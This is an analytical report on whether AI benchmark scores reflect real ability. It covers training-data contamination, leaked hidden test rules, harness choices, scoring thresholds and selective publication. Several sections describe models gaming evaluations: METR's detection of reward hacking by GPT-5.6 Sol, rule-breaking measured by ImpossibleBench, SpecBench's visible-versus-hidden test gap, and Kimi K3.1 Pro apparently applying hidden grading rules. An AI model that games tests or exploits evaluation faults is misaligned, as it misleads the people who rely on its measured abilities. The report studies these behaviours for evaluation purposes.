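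This is weak evidence of contamination. Replacing a name with a description adds a step to the question, so someone who had never seen the original would probably do worse too. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on paraphrases it had written. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions, which would make the drop on indirect versions 11.5 points instead of 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost more than 13 points on plain paraphrases, which is stronger evidence, but some of those paraphrases may have been confusing or wrong.

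In another experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or one word of the question and asked the models to restore it. Based on the models' success, they flagged 72.5% of 513 questions as memorised. They compared the results with random guessing, which almost never produces the right word. But a reader who knows the subject can often work out the missing word from context, for example by supplying "photosynthesis" in a question about how plants make sugar. Interpreting the 72.5% would require knowing how often the models restore words in questions written after their training.

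DeepSeek-R1 did not restore any hidden word or option exactly, but it came close to the hidden option in 76.6% of cases. The researchers interpret this as an unusual form of memory. A fault in how they collected or read the model's answers seems more likely, because DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29% on the original multiple-choice questions, where guessing would earn about 25%.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, took a stranger approach and degraded the questions. In their set-up, one copy of a model, the router, passes a question to another copy, the worker, which has to answer without seeing the original. In the clean condition, a single router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy condition, one or more routers delete part of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives their combined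 output. The measure is

G = (noisy score) − (clean score)

Song and colleagues argue that without contamination the average of G should be at most a small number ε, which allows for routers that fill in one another's omissions. They suggest that if G is clearly positive, the fragments have probably triggered recall of benchmark material. They found positive values of varying size in many models.

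The argument depends on ε being small, and the design doesn't ensure that, because the clean condition always has one router while the noisy condition can have several. If the single router drops or garbles a detail, several noisy ones may preserve it between them, so the noisy score could be higher without any contamination. Song and colleagues also predict that adding routers will turn more wrong answers into right ones, but this would also happen if the routers filled in details missing from one another's messages. The test used only 100 questions, so each is worth a full point, and trying several numbers of routers makes a positive G by chance more likely. Running the clean condition with as many routers as the noisy one, or repeating the whole procedure on newly written questions, would remove much of the doubt.

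### Changing a familiar task

Coding agents, models that work on a software project by editing files and running commands, are tested on tasks much longer than exam questions. New tasks of this kind are expensive to write, so some auditors alter existing ones. MaxxBench (Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, 2026) is based on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software jobs. It changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

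*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a replication with two models from Chinese companies:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Treating the 89 tasks as a random sample gives each drop a standard error of at most 6 or 7 points, and probably less because the two versions of a task are so similar, so the drops are likely to be real. The researchers conclude that the models may be overfitted to familiar tasks. But they didn't control for difficulty, and the changes may have made the tasks harder for any agent.

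Calculating the Inflation Score of Thankaraj and colleagues also requires the drop for a baseline model that never trained on DeepSWE material. The score subtracts that drop from the 15.8 points Kimi K3.1 Pro lost on the altered tasks, so inflation would be 2.8 points if the baseline lost 13 and 13.8 points if it lost 2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can't serve as the baseline because outsiders don't know whether it trained on such material. The two models' similar drops could mean either that the altered tasks are harder or that both models were tuned about the same amount.

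A suitable baseline would be a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out, preferably one that scores about as high on the original tasks, since a score of 84% can fall further than a score of 20%. Human programmers could also attempt both versions. Auditors could separate the changes by type. A rule about lowercase filenames hardly makes a job harder for a person, so a large drop on such changes alone would be more suspicious than a drop caused by rewritten starting code. Even then, the agent might just follow instructions poorly, which is a weakness for users but isn't evidence that the developer tuned the model to the benchmark.

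Two newer benchmarks change other parts of the task. *SWE-Shift* (2026) introduces a change while the agent is working, such as an edit by another programmer. In each of its 120 scenarios, the change can spoil the result if the agent ignores it, but the task remains solvable. The benchmark uses matched continuations for a controlled comparison. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives the agent a project that an earlier agent has worked on. It covers 90 DeepSWE tasks and keeps the original request and tests. The earlier agent had typically changed nine files and added more than a thousand lines, and in just over half of cases only one to three tests still failed. Starting from this partial work should reduce the value of a memorised route to the solution. However, a model that had memorised what the tests require would keep that advantage, unlike in MaxxBench, which also changes the tests.

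### Writing out the test

A drop in score is indirect evidence, and the third method looks for the test content itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied it to four public base models from the Chinese companies Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples followed by a test question, a normal way to test a base model, and let it keep writing after its answer, up to a fixed limit. Some models then produced other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt.

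The researchers repeated this for 20 benchmarks and counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the official answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the official solution word for word, so a different working program didn't count.

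By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in the original ("examble"). It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and 80.1% of GSM8K. In one run, it answered an OpenBookQA question and then produced 15 more questions in test-set order, 14 of which matched completely. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but little else. The DeepSeek and Tencent models reproduced 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval.

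A model is very unlikely to do this unless it has trained on the questions. It might guess the second half of a question when the tester supplies the first, but it could not guess a whole question with four options and the right answer, in the official order. Baidu may not have included the test sets on purpose, since copies of public benchmarks are common on the web and a poor filter would let them through.

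The one clear source of false matches was WinoGrande, a test of common sense built from pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. A model given one sentence can work out the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test, but the researchers warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage. Missed leaks are harder to measure. No model reproduced any complete item from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but a model can learn from a text without reciting it. The method also can't detect reworded duplicates.

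The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The researchers tested each base model once, at about the same time, and did not compare it with its predecessors. ERNIE's result shows that a recent release can be heavily contaminated, but establishing a trend in base models would require running the same test on several generations.

### Scoring leaked items as wrong

To estimate how much leaked items contributed to each score, the researchers recalculated it with every leaked item marked wrong and the number of items unchanged, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell from 80.01 to 75.03, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base from 77.95 to 76.48. About a third of DeepSeek's small loss comes from the false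 matches on WinoGrande, which the average includes despite the researchers' own warning.

Zero credit understates ability, because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question if it had been new. That can't be right for GSM8K. ERNIE's score there falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the maximum possible is only 19.9%, since the other 80.1% of the questions automatically count as wrong. Dividing 17.2 by 19.9 shows that ERNIE answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly. The same calculation is possible for the other heavily leaked benchmarks:

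| Benchmark | ERNIE, all items | ERNIE, zero credit | ERNIE, only items it did not reproduce | Other three models, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (6 items) | 76.4 to 98.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 | 88.4 to 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 | 71.7 to 85.3 |
| GPQA | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 | 47.5 to 50.9 |

The leak seems to have raised ERNIE's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE got about 76% of the reproduced questions right and 50% of the others. Unless the reproduced questions were much easier, the leak added roughly 9 points to its score, which is its entire lead over the other models. Giving no credit for the reproduced questions would put the estimate at 26 points. The difference was much smaller on GSM8K, where ERNIE got 92% of the reproduced questions right and 86% of the others, presumably because a capable model can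 solve most grade-school problems without the leak.

This calculation, applied to all 20 benchmarks, gives ERNIE an average of about 84 and keeps it in first place. That figure is probably too high, because some items ERNIE did not reproduce may still have been in its training data, especially on a benchmark where it reproduced four-fifths of the items. For example, HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with stricter tests. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the questions, but the matching rule counts only 6.1% as leaked because the official solution also has to match. ERNIE's ability on these benchmarks therefore probably corresponds to an average between 69 and 84, and its true rank among the four models remains unknown.

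*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. For a benchmark like GPQA, where 293 of the 448 questions remain, this is more useful than giving the score no credit. HumanEval has only six questions left, too few to rank models, so it makes sense to stop using it for models like ERNIE.

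### Recalling hidden grading rules

The grading rules in tests of agents can leak, just as exam answers can. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent works on a task by typing commands, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent doesn't see. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a report that has not been peer reviewed, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) found that the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule.

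The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used one attempt per task and an automatic judge, which checked whether the model stated hidden rules that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read while working. The judge flagged Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1 of 63. If the two models were equally likely to state such rules, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it began by listing its instructions, the judge flagged Kimi K3.1 Pro on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6.

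Some of these statements could be good guesses. In a task that asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the ranges of all four voices that the hidden test checks, although the task mentions none. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges, so a model might supply them unprompted, and asking it to list its instructions encourages it to invent some. The model's behaviour in a task on measuring radioactivity in food is harder to explain as guesswork. It considered an extra correction that it had physical reasons to make, but decided against it because its instructions supposedly forbade the step. The instructions did not forbid it, and the resulting answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

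The comparison with Kimi K3 provides the kind of baseline that the MaxxBench replication lacks. Both models faced the same tasks and judge, so the judge's errors and the ease of guessing should affect both, though a more capable model may also guess better. Schaeffer and Räuker's results with edited files are stronger evidence, because a model that was only guessing sensible rules should have followed the new instructions. Together, these findings make it likely that Kimi K3.1 Pro's training included Terminal-Bench tasks or very close copies.

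The difference between the models must have arisen largely in post-training. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, relays the developer Moonshot's statement that it used substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. If some of those tasks had the same graders as Terminal-Bench, the model could have learned the hidden rules without reading them, because training would have rewarded attempts that happened to follow them. This mechanism is a guess, and ordinary leakage of the test files would also explain the result.

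Kimi's scores rose very unevenly between the two versions. Franzen gives these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

Leaked questions would produce a pattern like this, but so would extensive training on agent tasks, which should help most on tests with many steps. The 15-point gain on business software is evidence of at least some general improvement. But in Moonshot's own comparison, the model is level with Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 25 points behind it on the research tasks of Terminal-Bench Science. Either poor transfer or weaker knowledge of science would explain that gap.

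Giving Kimi K3.1 Pro no credit where it may have used hidden rules gives a rough idea of how much those rules might matter. If every attempt in which it stated a hidden rule counted as a failure, its score would fall by at most about 23 points, from 67% to 44%, still more than three times Kimi K3's. But a model can obey a rule without stating it. When the model listed its instructions, the judge flagged it on about 52% of the tasks. If it had passed all of those tasks and got no credit for them, its score would fall to around 15%, hardly better than Kimi K3's. This second estimate is extreme, because many of those tasks would probably have been solvable without the rule, and the percentages come from slightly different sets of tasks. Still, recall of the tests could account for anything from very little of the 54-point gain to nearly all of it. Rewriting the hidden tests with different but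 equally reasonable rules and running both models again would narrow the range considerably.

### Closed models

These methods work best on models from companies that release their weights, so most of the developers named in the audits are Chinese. The continuation test needs a base model, and the leading American companies don't publish the base versions of their flagship models. The probe for hidden rules depends on reading the model's reasoning, which companies often hide or summarise in closed products. Models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have therefore been tested less in these ways, and the lack of similar findings about them is weak evidence that their training data are clean.

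In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark it had helped create, partly because test material had leaked into training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) provides some direct evidence of contamination in earlier American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For the closed models that have replaced them, an outsider's best option is probably still a private, matched replica of a benchmark, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, because it requires only access to the finished model.

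## How scoring choices change a reported result

Even with a private, well-matched test, the tester has to choose a harness, a rule for success and an answer key, and the developer often decides which of several results to publish. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one harness and 99.9% in another, with the same weights.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Their designers wanted to test how efficiently a player learns something unfamiliar, which is roughly what Chollet means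 by intelligence.

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists 25 public games and 110 private ones, with half of the private ones used for testing commercial models. The foundation made the private games harder and gave them few mechanics in common with the public ones because it had come to distrust its two older benchmarks. Their private puzzles resembled the public ones, and the foundation believes developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name.

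The score for a completed level is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a typical successful human player needed. A cap limits the credit for beating the human. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that plays the first two levels of a five-level game perfectly and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. Scores therefore stay low while a model is clumsy and climb steeply once it can finish games efficiently. A rise from 8% to 63% doesn't mean eight times as much ability.

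The foundation changed the scoring rule soon after release. At first, h came from the second-best of ten players, and a level could score at most 1. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at that point with 0.37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The April version of the paper takes h from about the middle of the players who finished the level and allows a small bonus for beating them. In that version, Opus 4.6 is first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. The newer rule is more lenient, which could explain why Opus 4.6 rose but not why GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so the foundation probably reran the models or changed something else too.

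The foundation's statement that humans solve 100% of the games also depends on a definition, because it kept a game only if at least two of ten testers finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A perfect score means playing every level about as efficiently as the people who completed it, which few individuals would do.

### Two harnesses for one model

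ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal. It gives every company's model the same interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes.

With minimal interfaces of this kind, the best score rose from 0.50% at the March release to 62.7% six months later. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives two of the steps between, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. For Astra, the foundation also used a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the record of play when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the private games at each setting of reasoning effort:

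| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and hardly any in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off works things out in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that work in private and lose it after each move.

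Before Astra came out, OpenAI had complained about this loss in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders. They reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest observations. When they turned on two settings, one that retains reasoning and one that summarises long records, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI argues that the higher score better reflects what customers get, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and its own products use both settings.

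ARC Prize argues for the lower figure partly because a shared interface keeps differences between companies' software out of the scores. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve these games using only its own notes. It has seen harnesses add human insight that the model lacks. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

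That last objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet agreed in a reply. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

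OpenAI's figure seems the better guide to what Astra can do. A person playing these games remembers why they made their last move, so a test that erases this memory is an odd measure of ability. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, but treating every model identically may not handicap them equally. A model that habitually writes full notes will lose less than one trained to rely on private reasoning.

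The worst comparison takes each model's score from a different harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point difference, and changing the harness adds the other 37.2. Sol would probably also have gained from its own developer's settings, as it did on the public games, so the 92-point difference overstates the progress between the two models. The 55-point gain in the Standard harness is still very large.

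Some of that gain could come from benchmark tuning. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well on a Witness game with common mechanics but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, though they don't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which is even newer.

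Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Its reason, which applies to both scores, is that the games are small, always respond the same way to the same action and have definite goals, while most problems outside a game have none of these properties.

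### Time horizons and the choice of threshold

To measure a model's time horizon, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first has skilled people complete a set of tasks, most of them software jobs, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

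where t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h. It is not the time that the model spends working, which is often much shorter.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a k of about 0.58. The curve then gives the model roughly a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 95% horizon of only about 2 minutes. The 95% figure is a long extrapolation, but it shows why "a five-hour time horizon" poorly describes what one can safely delegate.

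The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR (2026) switched to a new set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January of that year and re-estimated the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, though the new estimate may well be better.

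Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data, as they stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6 has twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 at the 50% threshold, but the two are practically level at 80%. Opus 4.6 also improves on Opus 4.5 by a factor of about 2.4 at 50% and 1.4 at 80%, so the reported pace of progress could differ a good deal depending on the threshold chosen. Neither factor is precise, because the intervals are wide. The 50% figure is relevant when someone can easily check the work and discard failures, and the 80% figure when checking is difficult.

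The form of the answer also affects the horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model can't write out its reasoning. That estimate isn't directly comparable with METR's figures because it comes from a different set of tasks, which Astra has nearly saturated.

### When a model breaks the rules

A threshold is of little use unless the tester can say what a success is. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, which is a form of reward hacking. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

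| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR then converts such rates into a task length, the horizon. When the curve relating success rate to task length is shallow, a modest change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon.

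METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who wants the job done properly. It may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding attempts where the model cheated could make the test easier, because a model may cheat most on tasks it finds hard. In Sol's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

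METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. Some of those benchmark results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of that review.

How often a model cheats also depends on the prompt. *ImpossibleBench* alters coding tests to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the rules. Stricter wording in the prompt cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on one version of the test. METR thinks its own results could be as sensitive to the wording of its tasks. If they are, different instructions could have given Sol a different horizon even under the standard method.

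### Visible and hidden tests

Cheating is easier to miss when a tester looks only at the final score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small data-format reader to an entire operating system. Each agent had a written specification and a set of visible tests that it could run as often as it liked. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as

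Δ = (visible pass rate) − (hidden pass rate)

All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three methods for searching through possible solutions. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents run longer did not reliably close the gap.

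The visible score is a poor measure of whether the program works, but Δ probably overstates deliberate gaming. An honest programmer can write a database whose features work alone but not together, and this would be counted in Δ as reward hacking. A program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests, as Zhao and colleagues argue, but an agent can fall short through lack of skill. They found deliberate exploits in some programs, but also found that weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from poor engineering. By contrast, in *ImpossibleBench*, where passing requires breaking the rules, more capable models generally cheated more often on the larger software tasks.

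Refusals are similarly hard to classify. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered both scores. When it left out the three fields where the filters were active, Astra moved into first place. A biologist choosing an assistant should count a blocked task as a failure, but someone estimating how capable a model is probably shouldn't.

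Many important jobs have no test that a program can run. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring pushes benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), partly addresses this problem by adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that capabilities with automatic checks kept improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results also depend on who does the judging, and a few experts'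 opinions are harder to reproduce than software tests.

### Errors in the answer key

Automatic tests can reject correct solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 faults in real software projects. People had already screened these problems once when OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them in February 2026, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required implementation details that the problem description left open, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it never mentioned.

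That share comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not extend to all 500 problems, because OpenAI deliberately looked where faults were likely. If no honest solution could pass the 82 problems, the highest honest score would be about 84%. A model might guess a required name, though, so the limit could be somewhat higher.

The faults also make the leaks that OpenAI found more useful to a model, because leaked details of what a faulty test requires can let the model pass when a better programmer would fail. Kimi K3.1 Pro's apparent recall of hidden rules on Terminal-Bench could help it in the same way. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it and judged about 30% of the tasks broken.

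How much such errors matter depends on what happens to the faulty items:

observed score = (1 − e) · p + e · m

Faulty benchmark items lower a model's score if the share of them marked correct is below the model's accuracy on the sound items, and raise it if that share is higher. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on sound items and 30% of the benchmark's items are faulty. If the scorer rejects every answer to the faulty items, the model gets 56%. If the tests are so lax that they accept any answer to those items, it gets 86%. Faulty items can also change how models rank, for example when the answer key contains a common mistake that one model makes and a better one avoids.

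Errors can be common in a benchmark even when specialists write the questions. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains a collection of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Scores from before and after that date aren't comparable, and adding 42 points to the old scores wouldn't correct them, because a problem with an error may still be answerable. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, which would be very unlikely if many of the official answers were still wrong, so the corrected key for that tier is probably sound.

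### Choosing which result to publish

A developer with several versions of a model can test them all and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It found that a few companies had tested many private variants before a release and could withhold the weaker results. Meta, for example, tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

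The practice inflates scores even if every variant is equally good. Suppose that each has a true score μ and that measurement noise, with standard deviation σ, pushes its observed score up or down at random. The expected score of the best of n variants is

E[best] = μ + c(n) · σ

where c(n) is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For n = 10, c is about 1.54. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 rating points, a company that tests ten identical variants can expect its best to come out about 15 points above the true score. With 27 variants, the figure is about 20 points. This assumes that the noise is independent, which is reasonable when different visitors vote on each variant. On an exam with fixed questions, some of the luck is common to all the variants, so picking the best gains less.

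The organisers of Chatbot Arena replied that any developer may submit variants, and that a company that tests more than its rivals is not treating them unfairly. They publish a score only for the version the company releases. They also objected that the paper's simulation treated variants as equally good, when some really are better and testing helps to find them.

Suppose a company uses votes to score ten variants of a model and releases the one that scores highest. If the variants' true quality varies as much as the noise in their scores, the winner's observed score is on average 2.2σ above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. About half of this lead is real quality and half is luck. Publishing only the released variant's score doesn't remove the luck, because the company chose that variant for its high score. The company could remove the luck and keep the benefit of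 testing by discarding the votes used to choose the winner and rating it again on new ones.

Developers also choose among settings and benchmarks. Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that an early draft of Astra's launch figures gave its ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published page gave 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's results in the Provider Adapter at maximum and high effort, respectively. The difference is trivial, but few people would expect a lower effort setting to score higher, and another set of games might well reverse the order.

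The choice of benchmarks made a larger difference. In OpenAI's launch figures, Astra was 10% to 20% ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in specialised fields, but both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's composite index at the time. Astra did worse than Sol on some of Artificial Analysis's tests, including customer support and reasoning over long documents. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can improve at the skills its developer reports on and get worse at others.

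Statistical tests would help readers discount small leads that may be due to chance, but benchmark makers seldom use them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The calculation is often simple. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and the first alone is right on 25 while the second alone is right on 15. The first leads by 2 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each of these 40 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur more than 10% of the time.

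## New tests and unsolved problems: evidence of broad ability

A leaked answer key or a favourable harness can raise a model's score on one benchmark. Either is much less likely to raise scores on dozens of benchmarks from different makers at once, so people who think the gains are broad emphasise agreement between tests. They also cite tasks that no model could have seen in training, including previously unsolved mathematical problems.

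### One score from many tests

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average would mislead, because few models have taken all the tests and the newer tests are much harder. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

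1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, describes how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, which lets Epoch compare models that have no test in common. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model is from the test's level.

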